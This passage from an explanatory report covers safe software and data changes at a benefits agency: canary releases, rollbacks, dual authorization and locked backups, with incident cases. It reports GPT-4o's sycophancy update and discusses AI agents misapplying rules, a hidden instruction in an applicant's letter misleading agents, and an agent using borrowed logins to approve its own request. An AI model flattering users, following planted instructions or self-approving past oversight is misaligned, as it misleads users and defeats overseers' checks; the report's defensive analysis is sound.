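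The agency should write its stop rule before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. For example, the software might turn the flag off if the share of reduced payments in the canary is more than one percentage point above the control's. If the new version is supposed to reduce some payments, staff also have to estimate how many. Spinnaker, an open-source release tool, combines several measures into a single score. Its *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a passing score of 95 and a marginal score of 75, and adjusting both with experience.

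Slack, the workplace messaging company, first had its software alert staff, who reversed the change themselves, and later made the reversal automatic. The harm to customers from faulty changes then fell 90% from its peak in early 2024, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Slack — Deploy Safety* (2025), a summary of the company's own account. Some of the fall may be luck, because this is a before-and-after comparison and a few large incidents can dominate such figures. Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*.

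### How many cases a canary needs

If a fault affects a share p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all unaffected is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that a canary of n cases includes at least one affected case is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault affects 4% of cases, a canary release of 75 cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. For a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 cases, the same chance requires about 30,000 cases. As a rule of thumb, the number of cases needed for a 95% chance is 3 divided by the fault rate. A small canary is therefore likely to catch common faults but miss rare ones. In a caseload of 1 million, a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 still harms 100 people.

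Rare faults often affect one kind of person. Suppose the 100 people are the only recipients with a pension from a particular foreign country. A random canary of 10,000 has a 37% chance of including none of them, and a canary in one city office may include none however large it is. Choosing cases by type works better. If the agency sorts its recipients into 50 types, with these pensioners as one type, and takes 20 of each, a canary of 1,000 is certain to include some of them. But the agency has to think of the right types, which is hard when the fault depends on an unusual combination of facts.

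Someone also has to recognize the faulty case as wrong. If the agency relies on complaints, and only one in ten people with a wrong cut phones within the month, the share of cases that staff can see are faulty drops from 4% to 0.4%. The chance of getting at least one such call from the 75 cases is then only 26%, and raising it to 95% requires about 750 cases.

A single call is weak evidence of a fault, because people phone for many reasons. If 2% of recipients call in an ordinary month, a canary group of 10,000 produces about 200 calls, usually between 172 and 228. The fault adds 40, just enough to stand out from that variation. Counting reduced payments is more sensitive. It is also quicker, because the agency can do it as soon as the software calculates the amounts, before it sends any money.

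### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent files describing new kinds of attack. On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, the company released a file that crashed the computers that loaded it. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many were in hospitals, airlines and government offices. The Social Security Administration closed its local offices to the public that day.

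The fault that crashed computers running CrowdStrike's software in July 2024 had been on customers' machines since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of file could use 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. The first four files of this type, sent in March and April, accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never looked for the missing value. One of the July files required a specific value there, and the computers crashed when the software tried to read it. The earlier files could not have revealed the fault, just as a canary release that includes no foreign pensioners cannot reveal errors in their payments.

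CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. These protections did not cover the files it issued frequently, which the company treated as configuration data, not code. A benefits agency may make the same distinction between its software and its tables of rates and income limits. A wrong figure in a table can cut as many payments as a programming error, so changes to both should be released in stages.

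A canary release would have worked unusually well here, because the fault crashed nearly every computer that loaded the file. A first stage of 1% would have limited the damage to about 85,000 machines. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing updates to one group of customers at a time, with a waiting period after each.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it, but some of the others could not stay online long enough to download the corrected version. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that staff had to repair computers one by one unless they could automate the work. Recovery took days, with more than 97% of the usual number of Windows machines running CrowdStrike back online by July 24, according to the company's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

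### Why rolling back code leaves the data behind

The same gap exists inside a benefits system. If staff turn off the faulty version at noon, it stops making wrong cuts, but the $900 amounts it saved that morning stay in the database. If the software stores its version number with every change, staff can at least list the amounts they have to restore.

The old version may also be unable to read what the new one wrote. Amazon Web Services' *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a program that starts compressing the data it saves. Once it has saved compressed data, engineers cannot go back to the old program, which cannot decompress it. Amazon therefore makes such a change in two steps. It first updates every server to read the new format while all of them still write the old one. After a few days, it switches them to writing the new format. Engineers can reverse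 either step on its own, but not both together, because the original program cannot read the new data.

Hodgson (2023), in *Expand/Contract*, describes a similar method for changing the structure of a database. Take again the agency that wants to split its single income field into wages and pensions:

1. **Expand.** The agency adds the two new fields and keeps the old one. When a clerk enters $400 in wages and a $300 pension, the software also writes $700 in the old field.
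2. **Backfill.** Staff fill in the new fields for existing recipients. Software cannot split an old total of $700, so they may have to use the application forms.
3. **Migrate.** The payment calculation starts reading the new fields. If it goes wrong, the agency can go back to the old calculation, which finds the right total in the old field.
4. **Contract.** The agency stops writing the old field and deletes it.

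After the last step, the old version no longer works. Hodgson has seen several teams struggle to finish, because they get the benefit of the change before they do the cleanup. For an agency, the greater danger is probably deleting the field too early, while another agency's weekly file still depends on it or the records schedule still requires the agency to keep it.

Rollbacks need their own test because they may leave a system in a different state from the original one, as Knight learned. The engineers of Amazon's DynamoDB database make this point in a passage that Willison (2022) quotes. They install each new version in a test system, deliberately roll it back and check that everything still works.

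### When like cases get different rules

A company is free to show a new checkout page to 1% of its customers, but a benefits agency that applies a new eligibility rule to 1% of recipients pays people in identical circumstances different amounts. The objection to this unequal treatment is strongest when a law changes what people are owed from a fixed date, because the agency then has no authority to keep paying the other 99% under the old rule. The objection is much weaker when the agency is only replacing software and legal entitlements stay the same, because any difference in payment is then an error that the agency can correct with arrears.

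In the United States, a program's own statute is usually a more serious obstacle to staged rollout than the Constitution. Federal law requires uniform national eligibility standards for food assistance, and a state's Medicaid plan must generally apply throughout the state. Equal protection law is more permissive. In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), a federal appeals court let New York try out work requirements for welfare recipients in selected districts, accepting that a state may test a policy before adopting it everywhere.

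An agency can test a new rule without treating people unequally by calculating every payment under both rules, paying the amount that the law currently requires, and storing the other for comparison. If the new rule should reduce 10,000 payments and the trial run reduces 50,000, staff can investigate the 40,000 unexpected reductions before anyone loses money. Because the trial covers the whole caseload, it also finds rare faults that a canary release would miss, if staff review the differences. Slack similarly ran ReleaseBot, the program that decides whether a release can continue, alongside human staff for a quarter before trusting it, according to the company's *The Scary Thing About Automating Deploys*.

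A trial run cannot show whether recipients understand the new letter or whether the bank accepts the new file. It also finds only cases where the two calculations differ, so it misses mistakes they share. As in a replay, the software must block outgoing messages. Google warns that test traffic on a billing system might charge real customers.

If a staged start is lawful, the agency has to choose who goes first. Selecting people at random, for example by the last digits of a case number, gives a fair comparison but is hard to explain to someone who loses money by it. Selecting by date is easier to defend. Many programs review each person's eligibility once a year, so the agency can apply a new rule at each person's next review, moving about 83,000 of the million recipients each month. The first month may be a poor sample, though, if the mix of recipients under review varies from month to month.

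The clearest legal basis for a staged rollout is a law that explicitly permits one. Britain's Welfare Reform Act 2012 let ministers introduce Universal Credit, which replaced six older benefits, on different dates in different areas. The government began in April 2013 at one jobcentre, in Ashton-under-Lyne near Manchester, with single unemployed people whose circumstances were simple. The full version did not reach every jobcentre until December 2018. Starting with simple cases limited the harm, but officials could learn little from the early stages about families with children, disabilities or irregular earnings.

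Some differences in treatment during the staged rollout of Universal Credit were unlawful. Two severely disabled men each lost about £178 a month when they moved to council areas where it had already replaced the old benefits. They would have kept the money if they had moved within the same council area. The High Court ruled in June 2018 that this was discrimination, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2020. An agency that introduces a rule in stages therefore also needs a rule for people who move from one stage to another, such as letting them keep their old payment until everyone is on the new system.

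### Changing the model or prompt behind an agent

An AI agent's behavior depends on its language model and its prompt, the written instructions the model receives with each task. Changing either is a release, even if the agency's own software stays the same. The agent that cut 40,000 payments could have started misapplying the rule because an administrator reworded one sentence of its prompt or because the supplier updated the model.

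OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, shows how a flawed change can pass its tests. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company released the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it, but this canary release measured user approval, which flattery can increase. Some of the company's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but it had no test for flattery and went ahead.

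An agency can compare an agent's old and new versions by running both on the same cases without acting on the results. Because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, staff should first run the old version twice. If its two sets of answers differ in 1% of cases, and the new version's answers differ from the old version's in 5%, the change probably accounts for most of the differences between versions. In a trial of 1,000 cases, a clerk would have about 50 differences to review, which would take a few days at most. The new version can then go through the same stages as any other release, with a flag to switch back to the old one.

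An agency can switch back only if the old model is still available, and suppliers regularly retire models. The agency's contract should therefore specify a fixed version that the supplier cannot change without notice, and require the supplier to keep the previous version running for at least several payment cycles after each update. The agent's log should also record which model and prompt produced each change, so that staff can find the payments a bad update altered.

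## Two-person control over privileged changes, 2013 to 2025

An agency can try new software on 1,000 people first and catch mistakes early, but an administrator who destroys the wrong encryption keys or deletes the last good backup does all the damage at once. The usual safeguard is dual authorization, which requires two authorized people to approve an action before the system performs it.

### From a request to a sealed command

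Suppose an administrator at the benefits agency wants to delete a storage volume that she believes holds only old test data. Under dual authorization, her login can only submit a request to delete it, with the exact command, the name of the volume and her reason. The software sends the request to a second administrator and will not accept her own approval.

If the approver accepts the command, the software computes its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and stores it with the approval. The software then checks the fingerprint again and runs the command itself, using a credential that neither the requester nor the approver holds. Without this check, the requester could get approval to delete volume 17 and then type 71 by mistake.

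Each approval can be used once and expires after, say, an hour, because a volume that was empty on Monday may hold live records by Thursday. A command to purge every case marked "closed" might cover 40 cases when it is approved and 40,000 when it runs, if a fault has changed the status field. The software should therefore lock the number of records into the approval too, and stop if that number has changed.

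Two-person control fails if the administrator can go around it. If she has an ordinary login to the storage system, she can delete the volume there. If she can edit the list of approvers, she can add a second account of her own, so changes to the list need two people as well.

### The NSA's rule for system administrators

Federal payments have long required two people, one employee to prepare the payment schedule and a certifying officer to approve it. System administrators had more freedom. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contract system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave the press thousands of the agency's documents. That month the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that about 1,000 administrators had similar access to parts of its network, The Washington Times (2013) reported.

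Alexander was then considering a rule that two people "with comparable levels of authority and experience" be present before anyone opened highly sensitive data, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*. The military had adopted a two-person rule after an earlier leak by the soldier Chelsea Manning, according to The Daily Dot, which noted that two people working together can defeat it. Alexander soon announced a "two-man rule" for the NSA. Schneier on Security's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes a report that administrators could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and that only teams of two could enter the server rooms. The NSA had to make changes at some 15,000 sites.

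The NSA was slow to put two-person control in place. At the request of Congress, the DOD Office of Inspector General (2016) audited the agency's new limits on privileged users. The audit covered seven measures, including two-person control over data centers and machine rooms, according to the security company Sophos. C4ISRNET (2017) reported that the measures "did not fully meet the intent" of reducing the risk from insiders and that the NSA had not cut the number of privileged users. *NSA's Insider Threat Program Shows Shortcomings* (ClearanceJobs, 2019) reports that the NSA's own inspector general, in a review period that ended in March 2019, found that the agency still had not properly implemented two-person access to data centers and equipment rooms.

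The NSA's rule, as Alexander described it, depended on one person watching another. An observer may not keep up with a fast typist, and cannot take back a file once it has left. A sealed command avoids the first problem because the second person reads it before it runs.

### Five federal controls that no baseline requires

The standard list of security measures for US federal systems is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Five of its entries call for dual authorization:

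| Control | What needs two people | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) | Privileged commands or other actions that the agency lists | Purging closed cases |
| CM-5(4) | Changes to parts of the system that the agency lists | Replacing the software that calculates payments |
| AU-9(5) | Moving or deleting audit records | Deleting the AI agent's log |
| MP-6(7) | Wiping storage media | Erasing a disk before disposal |
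| CP-9(7) | Deleting or destroying backups | Deleting Monday night's backup |

NIST also publishes baselines, which are minimum sets of controls for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high damage. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems* includes neither AC-3(2) nor the other four controls in any baseline. The high baseline has 370 controls, according to the online index *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* from myctrl.tools. In August 2025, NIST issued a minor release that added three controls to the catalog, none about dual authorization.

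An agency may add any of the five, but it fills in the list of commands itself and can keep that list very short. One likely reason they are optional is that a small agency may have only one database administrator on duty.

### Write access to a Treasury payment system

In early 2025 an access request at the Treasury went through the approval process and still produced the wrong result. The Treasury had appointed two employees to its Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) team, part of an effort the Trump administration had created to modernize federal technology and increase efficiency. They were to review the systems of the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which paid out more than $6 trillion in fiscal year 2025, over 88% of all federal payments, according to the Treasury inspector general's report *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026).

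One of the two, a technical adviser, received his own access. *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (2025), by a senior bureau official, describes the safeguards. The adviser could use only a bureau laptop that logged his activity and blocked USB drives and cloud storage. He could edit copies of the source code in a separate area but could not install changes in the live systems. His access to payment data was to be read-only.

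For one system, the Secure Payment System, the bureau gave him permission to change data as well, including payment amounts. Agencies use that system to create and certify payments. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) traced the mistake to the access request, which the requester had amended several times, switching between "read-only" and "read/write". The last entry before approval was "read/write", and the administrator who set up the account was unsure which to grant. The bureau also had no step for checking that the access it granted matched what it had approved.

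A seal alone would not have prevented this, because the software would still have granted the write access specified in the last version of the request. The approver needed a plain sentence on the screen, such as "This account will be able to change payment amounts", and a link to the plan, which allowed only read access. Each amendment should also have canceled any earlier approval.

Gioeli and the auditors give different dates for the write access. Gioeli's statement of February 11, 2025 puts its discovery on the morning of February 6, the day after the adviser used the account in a session supervised by database administrators, so he would have held the permission during that session. GAO and Treasury OIG date the access from January 31 to February 1, before he first logged in on February 5, so he would have had no chance to use it. The auditors are more likely to be right, because GAO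 examined the account logs, while Gioeli described the bureau's log review as preliminary. Neither Gioeli nor the auditors found any sign that the adviser changed data.

The other employee, a senior adviser, had no account but could ask bureau staff to open any payment system and show him data. Officials told GAO they could not list the systems he had seen, because this "over the shoulder" access left no logs linked to him. Dual authorization has the same weakness if two people share one login, so each person needs their own.

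On January 30 the technical adviser emailed a file with the names of more than 350 people, and what they had been paid, to two DOGE staff members at another agency. Bureau policy required him to encrypt the file and get approval from the chief information security officer, and he did neither properly. The file had a password, but the password was in the same email. The bureau's software, which mainly looked for personal data going outside the government, let the message through. Staff found the email only when they examined his laptop after he resigned on February 6. The bureau considered the disclosure low risk because the file contained no Social Security numbers or addresses. The case still shows that an approval rule does little if the software will perform the action without approval.

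Treasury OIG judged the access controls generally adequate, but GAO found that the bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 controls examined. The bureau agreed to start checking that the access it grants matches the access approved. In July 2026 the *Letter to Treasury re GAO DOGE Access Report* (2026) still warned the Treasury secretary of "unacceptable risks".

### How many errors a second approver catches

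If administrators submit 100 wrong commands and an approver misses 10% of them, 10 get through. Suppose the agency adds a second approver who also misses 10%. If the two approvers' mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so only one wrong command gets through.

Approvers often miss the same errors. If each misses a share p of errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always miss the same ones), the chance that both miss an error is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 10%, two approvers miss on average 2.8 of every 100 wrong commands if the correlation is 0.2, 5.5 if it is 0.5, and 10 if it is 1, which is as many as one approver would miss alone.

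Two approvers usually make the same mistake because they rely on the same information. If a volume labeled "test" holds live records, two approvers who read the label will both be misled. An approver who looks up when a program last wrote to the volume has a chance of catching the mistake. Approvers also need technical knowledge, because one who does not understand a storage command can only trust the person who wrote it.

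A second approver can make the first less careful. If each relies on the other and misses 30% of errors instead of 10%, nine of every 100 wrong commands get through even when the approvers' mistakes are independent, compared with ten for one careful approver.

Agencies use forms to appoint the officials who prepare and certify payments, and staff at a Treasury bureau must confirm that each form is complete before validating it. Treasury OIG recently tested 66 forms and found that staff had validated 31 incomplete ones, some of which lacked the official's signature or training date. The bureau responded with two levels of supervisory review. More reviewers may help, but software that rejects unsigned forms would catch missing signatures every time.

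The same audit found six duplicate payment schedules, worth nearly $300,000, in the international payments system. The system normally requires one person to create a schedule and another to verify it, but it did not reject schedule numbers that the agency had already used. The agency took 38 days to recover the money. The auditors came across the duplicates while filtering the data for anomalies, a check that should be automated.

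People are more useful where spotting an error takes judgment, but they need time. Reviewing 200 requests a day at two minutes each takes six hours and 40 minutes, so most approvers will skim instead. NIST staff have warned that AI agents can cause this approval fatigue, in which people click "allow" reflexively.

Approvers also see very few errors, which makes errors harder to notice. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, people searched images for a particular kind of object. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The 10% in the calculation may therefore be optimistic.

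An agency can estimate how often its approvers miss wrong requests by planting some that the software will never run. If they accept 12 of 50, they miss about 24%. The agency can then need fewer approvals by making more actions reversible. With soft deletion, for example, only the purge needs a second person.

An approver also has to be free to refuse. Someone who reports to the requester, or who has to explain every refusal to a manager with a deadline, will approve doubtful commands. Certifying officers have a strong reason to refuse because they are personally liable for wrong payments. Administrators usually have no comparable reason, so the agency should choose approvers from outside the requester's chain of command.

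### An AI agent as the second approver

An AI agent could review far more requests than a person, and could read the full list of affected records that a person would scroll past. Its weakness is that it may make the same mistakes as the agent whose work it reviews. If the agent that cut 40,000 payments had sent each cut to a copy of itself for approval, the copy would have run the same model and probably read the same misleading rule, so it would likely have approved nearly all of them. A model from another supplier may make different mistakes, but not if the error is in the rule both receive. A hidden instruction in an applicant's letter could also mislead both.

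The check is more independent if the second agent never sees the first agent's answer. The second agent receives the application and the regulation and works out the payment itself, and ordinary software compares the two amounts. If they differ, the case goes to a clerk. Where a programmer can write the rule exactly, ordinary software can also do the second calculation, more cheaply and with the same result every time.

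For destructive commands, a sensible arrangement is to let the AI agent block a request but require a person to approve any it doesn't block. The person may read less carefully because the agent has already checked the request, and the planted requests would show whether this happens.

An agent using borrowed logins in an administrator's browser may be able to submit a request and then approve it under the name of the person who was supposed to check it. Approval should therefore require a physical key that a person has to touch. The approver should not be the person who gave the agent its task, because then both steps would depend on one person's judgment.

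### Emergency access

Requiring two people for every repair can delay urgent fixes. If a full disk stops a payment run at 2 a.m. on the first of the month and the second administrator does not answer the phone, 1 million payments may be late. NIST advises agencies to consider this kind of risk where public safety depends on an immediate response.

The usual solution for emergencies is an account, often called "break-glass" access, that works immediately without an approver. Opening it alerts the security office, and the software records every command. The account expires after a few hours, and on the next working day someone who was not involved compares the commands with the reason the administrator gave. NIST's control for temporary and emergency accounts, AC-2(2), requires software to remove or disable them after a set time, and myctrl.tools lists it in both the moderate and high baselines.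 Federal agencies therefore must make emergency access expire, but they do not have to require a second person for ordinary access.

A review the next day cannot bring back a deleted backup, so the emergency account should be able to restart programs, add disk space and restore data, but not delete backups, logs or encryption keys. A full disk is a good test of this limit, because the quickest way to free space is to delete large files such as old backups.

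One person should always be able to pause an AI agent. It is less clear whether one person should be able to hold a payment file, because a hold on the last day the file can safely be sent delays everyone's money. One person's hold could lapse after two hours unless a second person confirms it, provided the bank's deadline leaves that much time.

The agency should also count how often administrators open the emergency account. A reviewer can read each log in full if they use it twice a year, but if they use it twice a week, they are probably avoiding the approval queue. The agency should then find out which of the queued commands need approval at all.

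## Write-once backups against privileged deletion, 2018 to 2025

A write-once backup is meant for the case where a person or program with administrator rights destroys the live data. It doesn't depend on anyone's approval, whereas an approval rule protects a backup only if the administrator has no other way to reach the storage.

### How one login reaches every copy

Suppose the benefits agency copies its database to a storage account every midnight and keeps the last 30 copies. The administrator who set this up can also delete old copies to save space, so anyone who steals her login can delete the database and all 30 copies within minutes. Ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key, often attack the backups first, because a victim with a good copy has little reason to pay. An AI agent running with her credentials could do the same damage while clearing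 storage it mistook for unused.

A standby database in another city doesn't protect against privileged deletion. To be ready to take over when the first machine fails, it copies every change within seconds, including a command to delete everything.

### The Opexus deletions

On February 18, 2025, a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies fired twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, in an online meeting. Over the next several hours they deleted about 96 databases of government information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* (2026). The department does not name the company, but The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info* (2025) reports that Bloomberg identified it as Opexus.

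Opexus hosted some agencies' data on its own servers in Ashburn, Virginia. It fired the brothers after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to fraud and to conspiring to break into government computers. During the meeting where it fired them, the company cut off Sohaib's access but not Muneeb's, according to Information Age's *Double trouble*. Muneeb deleted more than 30 databases before the meeting ended, according to *Virginia twins arrested for conspiring to destroy government databases* (2025), which cites Bloomberg's coverage of a report by the security firm Mandiant.

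The indictment alleges that he ran commands that stopped anyone else from changing the databases, then deleted them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* (2025), about a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. Many of the databases held freedom-of-information records, and some held investigative files. He also allegedly stole tax information on at least 450 people, which backups cannot undo.

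Authorities arrested both men on December 3, 2025. On April 15, 2026, both signed plea agreements, and the court accepted Muneeb's guilty plea. Sohaib changed his mind partway through his hearing. The judge later let prosecutors use the statement of facts he had signed, according to the opinion in *United States of America v. Sohaib Akhter* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. On May 7 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. He had looked up the password for his brother, and it belonged to someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. He faced up to 21 years in prison, and the court scheduled his sentencing for September 9, 2026. Muneeb has since written letters from prison trying to withdraw his plea, according to Sims in *Two brothers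 deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*.

The Record reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, certain agencies permanently lost every freedom-of-information request made between February 14 and 18. This looks like a recovery point of about four days. February 14 was a Friday and the next Monday was a federal holiday, so a last usable copy from that Friday would explain the dates. The missing requests were also the list of people who had written in, so an agency may not know whom to ask to apply again. Requesters who hear nothing may assume that the agency is slow.

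Another agency lost its request records from February 18 to March 18. No earlier backup could have contained them, because they date from after the deletion. An agency whose system is down for a month needs another place to receive requests, such as a mailbox that staff check every day.

Locked copies would have survived Muneeb's commands even though nobody had remembered to disable his login. The four-day gap, however, depended on how often the company made a copy. An agency can reduce such a gap to minutes by also sending the database's transaction log to locked storage every 15 minutes. After a deletion, staff load the last full copy and replay the log up to the moment before the first destructive command.

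### Object Lock

Amazon added Object Lock, the best-known write-once storage, to its online file storage service, S3, in 2018. Record-keeping rules for stockbrokers had already created a market for write-once storage, and an outside firm has assessed Object Lock against those rules.

S3 keeps files in containers called buckets. When a backup program saves a file in a bucket with a default lock of 35 days, S3 sets the file's retention date to 35 days after the time of saving. A backup saved on March 1 stays locked until April 5. Users can move that date later, but in the strictest mode nobody can move it earlier. If someone saves another file under the same name, S3 keeps both as separate versions, and the lock on the first does not change.

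According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, S3 refuses requests to permanently delete a locked version of a file. It accepts an ordinary delete request and reports success, but only adds a marker that hides the file. After an attack, the bucket may therefore look empty although every backup is still in it, and staff who don't know this may pay a ransom for data they already have. Restore software that takes the newest version could also load a file that the attacker saved as a newer version of the real backup.

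The protection depends on the mode:

| Protection | When it ends | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | On the retention date | Users with a special permission |
| Compliance mode | On the retention date | Nobody, except by deleting the whole AWS account |
| Legal hold | When someone removes it | Any user with permission to place and remove holds |

Governance mode stops most users from deleting a locked file, but not a senior administrator. Deletion requires a special permission and an explicit override in the request. Amazon's web console adds the override by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete a locked backup with the same clicks as any other file.

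Legal holds are also weak against an insider. They have no expiry date, which suits a lawsuit of unknown length, but anyone with the right permission can lift them. AWS's *Object Lock* describes a tool that can place them on or remove them from billions of files at once. A backup that its own administrators must not be able to delete needs compliance mode, plus a legal hold if a case requires one.

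With fixed retention dates, if the backup program stops on March 1 without anyone noticing and the locks last 35 days, the last good copy loses protection on April 5, and a cleanup job may delete it. S3 also offers a variable lock, whose retention date keeps moving forward until someone releases it. The agency could release each backup only after staff had tested a newer one. If the program failed, the last good copy would stay locked because there would be no newer one to test.

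### What can still destroy a locked copy

Even in compliance mode, a person who can close the AWS account can destroy everything in it, an exception listed in the table. The backups therefore belong in an account separate from the live system's, with an owner login that the database administrators do not have. The live system needs permission only to add copies. An agency whose contractor hosts its data should keep a locked copy in its own account.

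A lock that ends on a date also needs a reliable clock. Amazon runs the clock for S3, but an agency that runs write-once storage on its own machines has to prevent administrators from setting the time forward, because the storage might then treat current locks as expired.

If an agency reorganizes and nobody takes over the payments, the backup provider may eventually close the account. The contract should require the provider to notify several named officials and wait a long time before deleting anything. The agency should protect its encryption keys as carefully as the backups.

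The provider can also make a mistake. In May 2024 Google Cloud deleted a private cloud (a group of virtual machines reserved for one customer) that belonged to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members and over $135 billion in investments (UniSuper, 2024). When Google's staff set up the private cloud in early 2023, they left one field blank in an internal tool, according to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024). The tool filled in a one-year term, and the software deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper received no warning because Google sends one only before a deletion that the customer has requested.

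UniSuper had duplicated its systems in two places, and the software deleted both copies. Its chief executive, Peter Chun, described two geographically separate private clouds in Investment Magazine's *An implausible planning scenario inside the UniSuper member services outage* (2024), while Google, in a more detailed account, described one private cloud spread over two zones of a single region and said the fund's other private clouds were unaffected.

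Copies in Google's separate file storage survived the deletion, and UniSuper had others with a second provider. Members could log in again on May 9, a week after UniSuper announced the outage, and the last services returned on May 15. Pension payments continued throughout. After an outside audit, UniSuper reported in *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025) that it had lost no member data. The recovery still took two weeks of round-the-clock work because staff had to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, along with network and security settings, before they could use the data.

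An offline copy, such as a tape in a locked room, is out of reach of any login or provider. But if a courier collects a tape every Friday, the recovery point can be up to a week old, and staff may need days to load the data. An offline copy therefore makes sense as a last resort behind the locked online copies.

### The fire in Daejeon

A copy also has to be kept in another building. In late September 2025, a battery fire at South Korea's National Information Resources Service, a government data center in Daejeon, affected 647 systems and destroyed 96, according to Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire*. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reported that 95 of the 96 had backups. The one without a backup was G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files.

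Reports differ on how many people lost files. Government Technology gives 125,000 users, while The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* gives about 191,000 people in 74 agencies. *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* (Lee, 2025) gives about 750,000.

The explanation given for the missing backup was that G-Drive was too large and its storage too slow. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* called this puzzling, since 858 terabytes is small for a data center. That is about 4.5 gigabytes for each of the 191,000 users. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, a second copy would cost about $17,000 a month. Speed is a better excuse, since a 10-gigabit-per-second line needs about eight days to copy 858 terabytes, and a 1-gigabit line needs nearly 80. But only the first backup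 has to be a full copy, because later ones can contain just the files that have changed.

The systems with backups were also slow to return. To restore a service, an agency needs working machines as well as its data. By October 4, about a week after the fire, only 17.8% of services were back online. The services that had gone down included the emergency telephone line and the postal service.

### Restoring a date and keeping later work

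A full restore discards everything staff have done since the backup was made, such as the 3,000 correct changes that clerks made on the day the AI agent cut 40,000 payments. A partial restore keeps that work because staff copy back only what the agent damaged. This is difficult for records that both the agent and a clerk have changed.

If the clerks' work falls evenly across the caseload of 1 million, about 4% of their 3,000 changes, or 120, concern people whose payments the agent cut. Software can handle most of these cases by comparing each field separately. If the agent changed the amount and the clerk changed the address, the software restores the old amount and keeps the new address. If a clerk changed the amount after the agent did, the software cannot determine whether she was correcting the agent's error or basing the new amount on it, so a person has to read the file.

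Delay makes recovery harder. After ten working days the clerks have made 30,000 changes, and about 1,200 of them involve people the agent affected. By then other staff may also have made decisions based on the wrong amounts.

Partial restores can also break links between records. Suppose staff restore a deleted case from Monday's backup, but its caseworker left on Tuesday and the software has removed her account. The case now refers to an account that no longer exists, and may not appear on anyone's work list. Similarly, restoring the eligibility system to Monday while the payment system stays at Tuesday leaves some payments linked to awards that no longer exist. Staff should restore linked systems to the same moment or check every link afterward.

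If someone has deleted the whole database, staff have no live copy to compare with. They have to rebuild the missing work from other records, such as application forms, emails, the bank's list of payments and files sent to other agencies.

UniSuper's investments kept trading during the outage, and members sent in requests that its systems could not process. When members could log in again, the fund warned that the balances shown might leave out unprocessed transactions. It backdated requests to change investments so they took effect as if there had been no outage, which it could do because it knew when each request had arrived. It also extended a deadline for changing insurance cover by a week.

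In its *Outage update* (2024), UniSuper asked members who had already sent a withdrawal form not to submit the same request online, because the fund would treat it as a separate request and might pay them twice. An idempotency key would not have caught the duplicate, since the form and the online request were separate messages. Staff would have had to match them by member and amount.

### Restore drills

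An agency learns whether its backups work by restoring one. In a restore drill, staff load a recent copy onto empty machines and time the process from the decision to restore to the first correct payment calculation. They should use only the logins, keys and instructions that would survive the loss of the live system. Otherwise, the drill could succeed with a password that is stored in the live system and would be lost along with it.

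After a restore drill, staff have to check the agency's work as well as its files, because a program that starts without an error may still have lost a table. For the example agency, staff can calculate the next payment run from the restored copy and compare it with the live system's figure of about $1.2 billion for 1 million people. The totals should differ only by changes made since the copy. Staff should also practice restoring part of the data, say 500 records, since this is more likely to be needed than a full restore. They must block outgoing messages during the drill and wipe the machines afterward, because the copy contains a million people's personal data.

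Drills take staff away from other work, and a full one may need as much equipment as the live system. A reasonable schedule is a small drill every month and a full one every year, timed so that someone who didn't write the instructions can follow them.

### Costs, preserved errors and data that should be gone

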